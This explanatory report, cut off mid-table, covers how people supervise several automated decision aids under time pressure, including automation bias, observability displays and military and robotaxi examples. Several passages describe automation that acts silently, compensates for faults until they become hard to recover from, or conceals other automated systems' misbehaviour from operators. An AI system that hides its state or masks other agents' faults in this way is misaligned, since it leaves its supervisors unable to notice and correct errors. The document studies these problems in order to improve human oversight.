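# How People Oversee Several Automated Decision Aids under Time Pressure: Observability and Interface Design

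## Supervising several automated decision aids

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated equipment, watches it run and steps in when something needs correcting. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot is flying, as do operators in the control room of a power station. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early work on the subject, reviewed how people might run underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with the computer doing varying amounts of the work. Thomas Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a research review for the US Army, lists them in their usual order: planning what the machine should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Careless planning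 and instruction tend to create extra monitoring and intervening later.

Supervision becomes harder when one person oversees several programs at once and each runs faster than that person can follow. In a simplified, invented example, an officer responsible for a supply convoy oversees four software agents (programs that pursue a goal by observing, deciding, and acting or advising with some independence). The sensor agent monitors cameras, radar and drone video. The threat agent ranks detected objects by how dangerous they look. The route agent plans roads and detours. The action agent combines the output of the other three into a proposal, such as leaving the main road at the next junction. The officer has under a minute to approve or refuse each proposal before the next one arrives.

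### Advising and acting

A decision aid gives a person information, a prediction or a recommended choice, and leaves the decision to them. All four of the convoy officer's agents are decision aids in this sense. If the officer's superiors let the action agent radio the drivers without the officer's approval, it becomes an agent that acts, even though its code may barely need to change. In practice, the difference is that when the officer does nothing, an advising agent's proposal lapses, while an acting agent still directs the convoy off the road.

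Many arrangements lie between these two. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine does. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used ten-level scale for choice and action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it acts without any human input. The convoy officer works at level 4 or 5, depending on who radios the drivers. Sensing in the same system is almost fully automatic, so a single level for the whole system would be misleading.

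Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots mostly preferred consent because it left them more control, but they preferred exception when they were busy, short of time, or dealing with a complex or unimportant task. In their later simulation, pilots working by consent under time constraints often had difficulty spotting conflicts before they agreed, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Requiring approval under a deadline is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because a person can approve on time after checking very little.

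### What the supervisor brings to the decision

The value of the officer's approval depends first on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, an officer perceives a truck on a side road, understands that it is closing on the junction ahead, and anticipates that it will get there before the convoy. Even perception fails easily. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched video from an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle, and had to report whenever a target they had already found jumped to a new place on the map. They did very badly, and worst when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment.

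Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention that a task takes up. An officer may need little attention to read one proposal when the road is quiet, but all of it when two alarms are open and a driver is on the radio. Researchers broadly agree that workload relates demand to capacity, but, as *Dual Frequency Head Maps* notes in its survey of the term, they have no common definition or clear method of measurement. Comparing "workload" between experiments therefore requires some care.

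The officer also has a mental model of each agent, a working idea of how it behaves. If the officer believes that the route agent avoids weak bridges when it only minimises travel time, every detour is approved on a false assumption, and studying the map will not reveal the mistake. A wrong mental model may also have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. SA Technologies, a firm that works on situation awareness, lists as a possible cause that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they misunderstood what the autopilot would do with the number.

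People who are short of attention can save it by following automated advice instead of checking the evidence. This is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. An officer commits an error of commission by approving a detour without opening the drone picture that shows the bridge is down, and an error of omission by missing a threat because the sensor agent raised no alarm.

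The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, let alone a convoy. But the direction of the effect agrees with work on supervisory tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a study of fault diagnosis in which about half the participants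 followed a wrong diagnosis from the machine. They also cite evidence that operators over-rely on automation when they have several tasks but not when they have only one, which is a concern for anyone supervising four agents.

The last difficulty is that when automation stops, people who have only been monitoring it take over more slowly and less well than people who have been doing the work. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose the convoy officer has approved thirty detours in a row and the route agent then loses its map data. The officer now has to plan by hand with only a hazy idea of where the vehicles are, what state the roads are in and why the convoy made its last three turns. *Human control of AI systems* gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447 as cases where operators could neither work out why their systems had failed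 nor fix the problem. One proposed answer is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels between manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved.

In software operations, people still commonly have to take over from automation. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, coded 189 incidents in which automation played a part and found that people had to intervene to resolve 75% of them. That figure leaves out the occasions when the automation worked and nobody wrote a report. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the need for people to step in when things go wrong as one of the ironies of automation.

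### Two sources of time pressure

Some of the officer's time pressure comes from the pace of events, because the truck will reach the junction in fifty seconds whatever anyone decides. People under this kind of pressure use less of the available information. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2007 study by Mosier and colleagues in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster and less accurately because they did not use some of the cues they had.

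The rest of the time pressure comes from the agents, which can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them. The US Air Force has measurements from a 2025 series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, software matched weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent thirty seconds on each solution would need fifty hours to read one tool's output from that hour.

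The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more guarded, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the ten were viable. He said the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts can be true, since people also make unworkable plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment only 48% of the human plans were viable, and they took around 19 minutes, while the best AI tools reached 97% in under a minute.

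These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best machines with typical people. Taken at face value, they make a strong case for using the tools. The tools also change the supervisor's task. At 97%, about one plan in thirty-three is bad, and it looks much like the others and comes from a source that has just been right many times. Chen and colleagues report that operators rely most on wrong advice when it comes from a highly accurate aid. An organisation can reduce this kind of time pressure, though not the kind the truck creates, by having the agents offer three plans instead of three hundred.

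### Agent Network and the 2026 testimony

Work much like the convoy officer's already exists on a larger scale. Perez reports in the technology outlet MeriTalk that the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) unveiled a programme called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In the terms used above, it is a set of decision aids. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation but published no results with the announcement.

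A month earlier, on 14 May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, had submitted testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee with wartime figures for two other systems. These were the Maven Smart System, a mission-control platform built around a digital map, and its accompanying data platform. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credited them with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he gave the gain in Central Command's region as "from weeks to hours". The two figures may describe different steps, since the second concerns synchronising targeting across a whole region. But he did not define when either measured period starts and stops, and he gave no error rate or figure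 for how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

Other official numbers have the same gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an Army corps using Maven did with a 20-person team what had required 2,000 people in 2003. This is a large saving in labour, but the comparison does not show how well the 20 people could check the software's output. Stanley also counted more than 60,000 AI agents that the department's in-house AI platform had deployed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an unnamed intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme considers keeping track of how every agent performs a major challenge. One official's remark is weak evidence, but the announcement and the testimony offer no data on this problem. Together, the official statements and the DASH experiments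 make a good case that the machines are fast, but they do not establish how often a commander notices a bad option.

### Remote help for driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo runs a civilian version with the roles reversed, so the vehicle acts and the person advises. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants answer when a vehicle sends a question rather than watching the vehicles continuously, and the vehicle's software may reject the answer.

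On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's vehicles treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 that people had to retrieve by hand, and an ambulance held up for 40 minutes.

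One assistant for 43 cars may be ample when the cars run into trouble one at a time. But the blackout caused the same trouble for hundreds of them at once, and a staffing ratio based on an average doesn't protect against that. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing them in the right order. That is difficult for a remote service that treats each vehicle as independent. Part of Waymo's remedy was to increase automation by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

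People can answer an automated system's question wrongly even when they are not rushed. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary account does not establish why the assistant got it wrong. It would help to know whether the screen showed a clear view of the lights, a poor one, or little more than the question.

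The convoy officer is in the same position with every proposal, and so is a commander reading options from Agent Network. In this field, an agent's observability means that people can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. What must people in this position be able to see to understand an agent this way, and what can designers, trainers and commanders do when they cannot show that information?

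## What makes an agent observable

Much of what researchers know about observability comes from airline cockpits, where pilots have supervised several linked automated systems since the 1980s. Woods and Sarter (1998) drew together simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Much like the convoy officer, the pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it had done that, what it would do next and how to stop it. One warned that changes could creep in "unless you stare at it".

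### Strong and silent automation

Woods and Sarter described cockpit automation as strong but sometimes silent. Strong automation has the authority to act without a new instruction, as when an autopilot changes mode because of its internal logic or a change in outside conditions. Silent automation gives the crew little sign of the change. If the crew's mental model also has gaps, the likely result is an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

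Crews usually found out from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flew straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover. The cockpit's indicators of the automation's mode did not help much.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may hold the aircraft level by applying more and more correction until it reaches its limit. The crew then take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. Woods and Sarter point out that in a good human crew, the pilot who was flying would mention the extra effort, or the other pilot would see it and ask.

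The convoy's route agent could fail in the same way. It might keep finding small detours around flooded roads. Each proposal looks routine, and nothing on the screen shows that the agent has fewer roads to choose from each time. When the last usable road floods, the proposals stop, and the officer has to start planning from a place with no good route out.

In the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew did not know it existed when they tried to counter it.

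Woods and Sarter were summarising their own research programme, which found the same pattern in simulators, in ordinary flights where it did no harm, and in a small number of accidents. This is good evidence that silent automation causes trouble. It is weaker evidence about how much any particular display would help, because they do not report a trial in which better displays reduced accidents.

### Observability and directability

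In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers need to build two properties into automated agents from the start. Observability lets people see what the agents are doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process". Directability lets people redirect the agents smoothly when they see a need.

A display has to show the state of the process as well as the state of the agent. "Route agent: replanning" correctly describes the agent, but it is not much use to the officer unless the screen also shows that replanning will take sixty seconds and the convoy will reach the junction in forty.

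Observability without directability lets people diagnose a problem but do little about it. Often the only remedy designers provide is to switch the automation off and take over. Woods and Sarter criticise this arrangement because the work is then either fully automatic or fully manual. Either the machine works without the person's knowledge, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. For example, by the time of the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, Boeing had told pilots about MCAS and how to disable it. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but at that speed they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air.

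An officer with finer controls could bar one road, change a priority or ask for a second option, and leave the rest of the planning to the route agent. But these controls are only useful if the officer can tell when to use them, which is why Christoffersen and Woods treat observability and directability as a pair.

Woods and Sarter had earlier set out three requirements for new displays of automation. The displays should emphasise transitions, because people can easily miss a change if the label reads the same before and after it. They should show what ought to happen next and when. They should also form patterns that a person can check at a glance, without piecing together individual items. For the convoy, a map might show the planned route ahead of the vehicles and a countdown at the next decision point, and a road that the agent has just abandoned might fade slowly instead of vanishing.

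The moving map in cockpits of the time was a good example of an observable display. It showed the aircraft's horizontal course and where it would lead, so pilots could spot trouble quickly. The automation's modes were displayed poorly, as small text labels on the main flight display, and telling pilots to watch the labels more closely did not generally work. By Woods and Sarter's demanding standard, a set of displays is observable if it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

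More signals are not always better. An alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold often comes too early or too late, and a tone that sounds whenever the automation acts soon becomes annoying. Woods and Sarter preferred feedback that builds gradually as the automation approaches its limits. For example, the route agent could show how many usable roads remain, with more emphasis as the number falls. Woods and Sarter also warned against adding a new indicator each time a problem arises, because the extra data makes it harder for the crew to find what matters.

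Progress since then has been slow. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of seminar slides, promotes "What's Next" diagrams, which track what a group of software agents will do next alongside other events. Twenty-seven years after Woods and Sarter asked for future-oriented displays, the slides list custom examples but no tools that work at scale.

### What to show about one agent

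The cockpit research established that people need better feedback, but it did not list what designers should put on the screen. Several researchers have since tried to write such a list.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, applies the three parts of situation awareness to the agent. In its SAT model, level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 is what it projects will happen, including the chance of failure and the uncertainty in the projection. A designer can leave a level out. When time is short, for example, an officer may need only the proposed action and its likely result, which come from levels 1 and 3.

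*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) shows how designers applied the levels to a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Level 1 included the robot's location, its resources and what it detected around it, among other things. Level 2 added the main reason for its current plan, such as saving time. Level 3 added its projected arrival time and resource use, with faint halos around some icons to mark uncertain information. Several experiments have since compared displays that add information level by level.

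Chen and colleagues argue that people should trust an agent less when information about it shows that it is unreliable. The aim is for people to accept correct advice (a hit) and refuse wrong advice (a correct rejection). A display that only made the officer trust the route agent more would increase hits but reduce correct rejections.

The original SAT model describes information that goes from the agent to the person. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed in 2013 that information has to go both ways. In his account, people need to know a robot's purpose, its progress with the task, the principles behind its decisions, and what it has detected around it. The robot needs information about how the team has divided the work and about the person's condition, such as whether they are overloaded or tired. The 2018 article also extends the SAT model to include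 information that goes from the person to the agent.

In coactive design, a method developed by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, the designer starts from the work instead of the agent. The designer breaks a job into tasks, notes who can do each one and who could help, and then works out who depends on whom. A dependency may be strict, meaning that one party cannot proceed without the other, or optional, as when one party could give the other a warning. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, describe the properties that these dependencies require. Observability concerns past and present status, predictability lets others rely on what an agent will do, and directability lets them influence it. (Christoffersen and Woods, like the definition at the start of this topic, include the agent's next actions in observability, but the practical requirements are much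 the same.)

Suppose the route agent proposes switching from the main road to a river road because a truck is blocking the way ahead. As before, the agent minimises travel time and ignores weak bridges, though the officer believes it considers them. The table shows how each account applies to this proposal.

| Account | What it covers | The route agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| SAT model | Level 1: state, goal, proposed action | Turn off at the next junction and take the river road |
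| | Level 2: reasons and constraints | Fastest road that avoids the blockage |
| | Level 3: projected result and uncertainty | Arrival 12 to 20 minutes late; the road may flood |
| Lyons | Purpose | Minimises travel time; ignores bridge strength |
| | Progress with the task | Two of five stages of the detour planned |
| | Principles of decision | Compares travel times from last month's road survey |
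| | Surroundings | Heavy rain near the river |
| | Division of work (known to the agent) | Agent proposes, officer approves, drivers report hazards |
| | Person's condition (known to the agent) | Two alarms open, so minor route changes can wait |
| Coactive design | Observability | Which road and bridge reports have reached the agent |
| | Predictability | It will propose a new route if the delay passes 20 minutes |
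| | Directability | The officer can bar a bridge and get another route |

These approaches overlap a lot, but they differ in how well they would reveal that the agent ignores the weak bridge. Level 2 of the SAT model covers the constraints that an agent considers. The officer is mistaken about a constraint the agent doesn't consider, so a level 2 display could be complete and truthful without correcting the mistake. Lyons's category of purpose would correct it if the designer thought to mention what the agent ignores. Coactive design is more likely to expose the gap, because the designer has to write down that somebody must check the bridge and then find out who can. The agent can't, the officer can if the screen shows load limits, and the lead driver can by stopping to look.

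The designer has to repeat this thorough analysis for every task, and its quality is limited by how well they can foresee what people will depend on. The SAT model is quicker to apply and easier to test in a laboratory, since an experimenter can add one level at a time. It does not specify when the officer should get the information, and the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller has objected that much of this information could come before or after the mission.

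Sometimes designers have to change the agent itself, not just its display, to make it observable. Johnson and Vera give the example of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The original bumped around at random, so it had no plan for an interface to show. A later model built a map and planned a route, so the owner could see which areas it had cleaned and how long the job would take. If the convoy's route agent recalculates from scratch each minute and often switches between two nearly equal roads, its designers may have to make it stick to a plan before anyone can predict what it will do.

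### Logs, explanations and hidden automation

Software engineers use observability in a related sense. In *Observability, insights, and automation*, an IBM article for software developers, Bailey, Wright and Boyette define it as how well an operations team can understand a system's internal condition from its external outputs alone. They consider a system highly observable if it puts out enough data for people to understand how it is running.

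By that standard, a convoy system that logged every sensor reading and every route it considered might do very well, since an engineer with an afternoon and a search tool could reconstruct any decision. But the officer has less than a minute and doesn't know what to search for. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from observability, which they define in terms of the mental work needed to get meaning out of the data. They note that after an accident, reviewers who know the outcome often remark that all the necessary data was there and wonder why nobody put it together. They see this remark as a sign of a particular kind of accident, in which people and automation together turn a minor problem into a serious one, rather than as evidence that the crew were careless.

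Explanations after the fact have uses other than observability. If the route agent gives its reasons only after the convoy reaches a collapsed bridge, the officer can still improve their mental model and an investigator can find the fault, but it is too late to prevent the wrong turn. The same reasons would have contributed to observability if they had reached the officer before the turn, in a form short enough to use.

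The word "transparency" causes more confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Johnson and Vera use it as a synonym for observability. In this field it more often means information that designers deliberately show, as in the SAT model, though showing information doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the agent. But computer engineers also call a process transparent when users don't notice it at all, such as when a service switches to a backup server without its customers learning that the first one failed.

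Hiding changes from users is usually good in a web service. In the convoy, a route agent that switched "transparently" in this sense from live road reports to a stored map would be an example of silent automation. A specification that requires transparent operation should therefore define whether such changes must be hidden from the operator or visible, since two competent teams could otherwise build opposite things.

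### A formal test

Control engineers use a mathematical definition of observability that Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works and what inputs it received can recover its internal state from its outputs over a finite time.

The state of a truck moving in a straight line at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position *p* and its speed *v*. After each interval Δ*t*, its position becomes *p* + *v*Δ*t*. If a screen shows only the position, a viewer can work out the full state from two successive readings, because the speed is the difference between them divided by Δ*t*. A viewer who sees only the speed can't work out the position from any number of readings.

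In a linear system, the state *x* changes according to *x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) and the output is *y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*). To test whether the system is observable, engineers stack the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of state variables. The system is observable exactly when the stack has rank *n*, because it then gives *n* independent equations for *n* unknowns. The truck is observable from a display of position, which gives the independent rows (1, 0) and (1, Δ*t*). A display of speed gives the row (0, 1) twice, so the truck's position can't be determined from it.

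This definition is too strict a standard for displays, because the officer doesn't need every variable inside an agent. It is also too lenient, because it counts a state as recoverable no matter how much watching and calculation that takes, and the pilot who had to stare at the display would not have called that observable.

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion published a test for displays that is closer to what a supervisor needs. It requires a model of the machine, a list of the states the user must tell apart to do the task, the display, and a model of what the user knows about the machine from training. The display is adequate if the user can always determine which of the listed states the machine is in and which one it will enter next.

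In simplified notation, the core of the requirement is as follows. Let *s* and *t* be any two states that both fit everything the officer has seen and heard so far. Let δ(*s*, *e*) be the state that follows *s* after an event *e*, and let *c*(*s*) be the category of *s* that matters for the task. The display passes if, for every such pair and every event, *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*) and *c*(δ(*s*, *e*)) = *c*(δ(*t*, *e*)). In other words, any two states the officer cannot tell apart must share a task category now and after any next event.

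Suppose the convoy's sensor agent follows a truck with a live sensor when it has one. When trees block the view, it extrapolates by moving the truck's symbol at the last known speed and in the last known direction. The screen reads "TRACK" in both cases, but the officer cares whether the position on the screen is right.

While the truck drives straight on at the same speed, a live view and an extrapolation both give the right position. Suppose a lookout then radios that the truck has turned. The symbol turns too if the agent has a live view, but continues straight if the agent is extrapolating. If the truck was heading east at 15 metres per second and turned north, the extrapolated symbol will be 300 metres too far east and 300 metres too far south after twenty seconds, or about 420 metres from the truck. The interface fails the test because the display before the turn was the same whether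 the later position was right or wrong.

One extra symbol repairs it:

| Source of the position | Original display | Repaired display | Position after the truck turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sensor | TRACK | TRACK | Right |
| Extrapolation | TRACK | TRACK~ | Wrong |

With the repaired display, an officer who knows what the mark means can predict the result of a turn. The repair still depends on the lookout to report the turn. If nobody does, an officer who sees "TRACK~" knows that the position could be wrong but not whether it is. No symbol can show a fact that no sensor or person has observed, so the remedy is another sensor or lookout.

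A designer can also use the test to decide what to leave out. If the agent's live view sometimes comes from radar and sometimes from a camera, and both follow a turn equally well, the display can label both "TRACK". Heymann and Degani later developed an algorithm that merges states in this way to generate a simpler interface. Removing unnecessary distinctions may help an officer watching four agents as much as adding the one the officer needs.

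Hidden states multiply when there are several agents. Suppose each of the convoy's four agents has a normal mode and a fallback, and shows "READY" in both. The threat agent may be using an old list of known vehicles, the route agent a stored map, and the action agent a default rule in place of a missing input. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 joint states behind one unchanged display, and in only one of them is every agent working normally. Ten such agents would have 1,024. (These are counts and not probabilities, since fallbacks may be rare.)

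Four marks, each showing whether one agent is in fallback, are enough to distinguish all 16 states. A single mark on the final proposal, showing that at least one agent is in fallback, would be quicker to read. That is sufficient if the officer would reject the proposal in all 15 abnormal states. But the officer needs to know which agent is in fallback if the right response to an old map is a phone call and the right response to an extrapolated truck position is to check the drone picture.

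Agents can also conceal one another's problems. When the sensor agent extrapolates, the action agent may be working perfectly and still propose a turn into the path of the truck. Woods reports that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that automated systems can obscure the misbehaviour or wrong settings of other automated systems. Some compensated for another system's fault, which put the aircraft into unusual states that were even harder to recover from. The researchers studied flights that had gone wrong, so the re-analysis shows that this happens but not how often. It does suggest that a warning mark on the sensor agent's position should also appear on any proposal that relies on that position.

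With larger systems, software has to do the checking. In a 2013 review, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe how researchers have used formal verification, which means mathematically proving whether a model has some property, to look for potential mode confusion between people and automation. They note that the proof applies to an "appropriately scaled model" of the system. Somebody has to decide what to leave out of the model, and if they leave out a hidden fallback, the verification will not find it.

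### Limits of the test

A display can pass the formal test and still be poor. "TRACK~" passes, but it is a small text label of the kind that pilots failed to notice in the cockpit. Under the test, a faint mark in the corner is as good as a symbol that visibly dissolves, because both differ from plain "TRACK". The test does not measure whether a display meets Woods and Sarter's standard of helping people notice what they were not looking for, so designers have to check that separately by watching people use the display while they are busy with other things.

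The test also takes the user's knowledge as given. Degani and Heymann's method can reveal that a manual omits a mode or describes it wrongly, but not that the officer has forgotten what the mark means, or takes it to mean "approximately right" when the symbol is wrong by 420 metres.

The greater difficulty today is that many agents have no short list of states. A conventional autopilot has a countable set of modes that its engineers named, but a threat agent trained on millions of images has no mode that corresponds to mistaking buses for tankers. Whether it makes that mistake depends on the picture, and its designers may not know which pictures cause it. Johnson and Vera use the term "invisible incompetence" for limits that people cannot see. One of their examples is that very small changes to the data can cause learned perception models to make errors. If an agent keeps what it learns between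 missions, a proof about last month's version may also not hold for this month's.

Designers can still define a few states for such an agent, such as whether its pictures are recent, whether its sensors agree and whether the scene resembles the images it learned from. They can apply the test to these states and fix the display where it fails the test. But the agent could have a recent, clear and ordinary picture and still rank a school bus as the most dangerous vehicle on the road. All these indicators would then be normal, and the officer would need another way to catch the error.

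## Displaying large amounts of layered information

An officer who opened the drone picture would see at once that the threat agent had put a school bus at the top of its list. But the officer also has other camera feeds, radar tracks, the reasons for each ranking, the state of three other agents and the timetable for the whole delivery to check. This information is layered, meaning that it describes one situation at several levels, from raw data through single agents to the whole mission. The officer can look at only a little of it before the next proposal arrives, and nothing on the screen indicates that the drone picture is the one to open.

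### Alarm floods and data overload

The worst accident at a US commercial nuclear power plant began on 28 March 1979, when a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused the reactor to shut down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that nothing in the control room indicated that the valve had stuck, and no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core. The operators relied on the level in another vessel, the pressuriser, which looked acceptable. Hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators pursued several wrong explanations, ignored some of the evidence against them, and took actions that made the problem worse, and part of the core melted.

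The operators had too many alarms and too little data about what mattered, such as the coolant level, which no instrument measured. A tidier alarm panel could not have supplied that measurement, although it might have made its absence easier to notice. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) quotes an operator who would have liked to throw the panel away because it "wasn't giving us any useful information".

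Two remedies for data overload work only if someone already knows which items matter, and Woods and colleagues consider that the real difficulty. The first remedy is to show less, based on the common diagnosis that overload is clutter. An old design guideline put the ideal share of lit pixels on a screen at 18%. The second is to have software read or sort the items, because there are more than anyone can read in the time available. Woods and colleagues accept that overload feels this way to many people. Knowing which items matter is hard because what a piece of data means depends on other data, on what has happened so far and on what the observer is trying to do.

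The significance of a message that valve X is closed depends on the state of the plant. The closure may be routine, but it is a fault if the valve should be open. If the valve is on a supply line to a tank, the plant has lost one way of filling the tank, and if the tank was being filled through that line, the flow has stopped. None of this matters much if another line is available or nobody needs the tank. Similarly, during the Apollo 11 moon landing, the same computer alarm could be trivial or a reason to abort, depending on whether it kept recurring and what the other indicators showed.

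People handle large amounts of layered information well in ordinary surroundings. The psychologist Max Wertheimer wrote in 1923 that when he looked out of a window he saw a house, trees and sky, not 327 shades of brightness and colour. Woods and colleagues conclude that a display has to organise data into meaningful objects before people can select among them. Adding marks can therefore reduce clutter. For example, forty vehicle symbols on a blank screen are hard to read, but if the designer draws the roads underneath, an officer sees three streams of traffic and one truck driving across a field.

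### Display techniques and what they hide

A designer can start with an overview and let the officer open the detail. Four tiles, one for each agent, take up little space. But the officer has to suspect a problem before opening a tile, and the threat agent's tile would stay green even with the school bus at the top of the list. A better overview shows the individual items. Woods and colleagues describe a display for planning medical evacuation flights that shows each patient as a small mark. Together the marks show the state of the schedule and its bottlenecks, and the planner can still follow one patient. With thousands of marks, though, one odd patient would again be easy to miss.

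Grouping by function puts all the information about one job in one place, whichever agent it comes from. A "scouting" group, for watching the road ahead, might include the drone's battery, its camera and the radio link to the lookout. However, a single fault can then produce warnings in separate groups. If the drone also relays the convoy's radio messages, its failing battery produces a small warning under "scouting" and another under "communications", and the officer may treat them as two minor problems.

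Displays of change and trend reduce how much the officer has to remember, such as where a truck was two minutes ago, but they are poor at showing that something has failed to change. If the trucks have been driving for an hour, a flat line on a fuel gauge is a sign that the gauge is broken, yet it looks reassuring. To make the fault visible, the display also needs a line for the expected fuel level, which somebody has to work out.

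Alarm priorities are quick to read and easy to build. The designer assigns each alarm to one of two or three levels and makes the top level most prominent. But the levels stay fixed when the situation changes. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the crucial piece of data is usually unimportant. If priorities change with the situation instead, the software has to identify the situation correctly, and a mistake will demote the wrong alarms.

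Every screen an operator has to open makes it easier to get lost. Traditional control rooms gave each instrument a fixed place on the wall, so an operator could notice a change out of the corner of an eye. Computerisation replaced the wall with a few screens, and Woods and colleagues compare the result to looking through a keyhole. Designers can reduce this disorientation by keeping items in fixed positions, showing a small map of the whole system, and highlighting the selected truck on every screen. These cues take up space, and a fixed layout works best in the situations its designer anticipated. Strong highlighting may also hold the operator's attention on the selected truck when another has become more important.

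### Ecological interface design

Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente introduced ecological interface design in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Designers using this approach start by analyzing the work people need to do and the limits on it, such as physical laws and equipment capacity. They then make those limits visible on the display, so that people can deal with events the designers did not foresee. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies perception in real environments.

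The main tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels. Moving down a level shows how the system achieves something, and moving up shows why it needs it. Suppose the convoy must reach a field hospital no more than 40 minutes late and without losing a vehicle. Its drone hovers above the lead truck and films the road ahead, but the camera lens fogs up.

| Level | What it describes | In the convoy | Effect of the fogged lens |
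|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Goals | Arrive at most 40 minutes late, with every vehicle | A vehicle may be lost |
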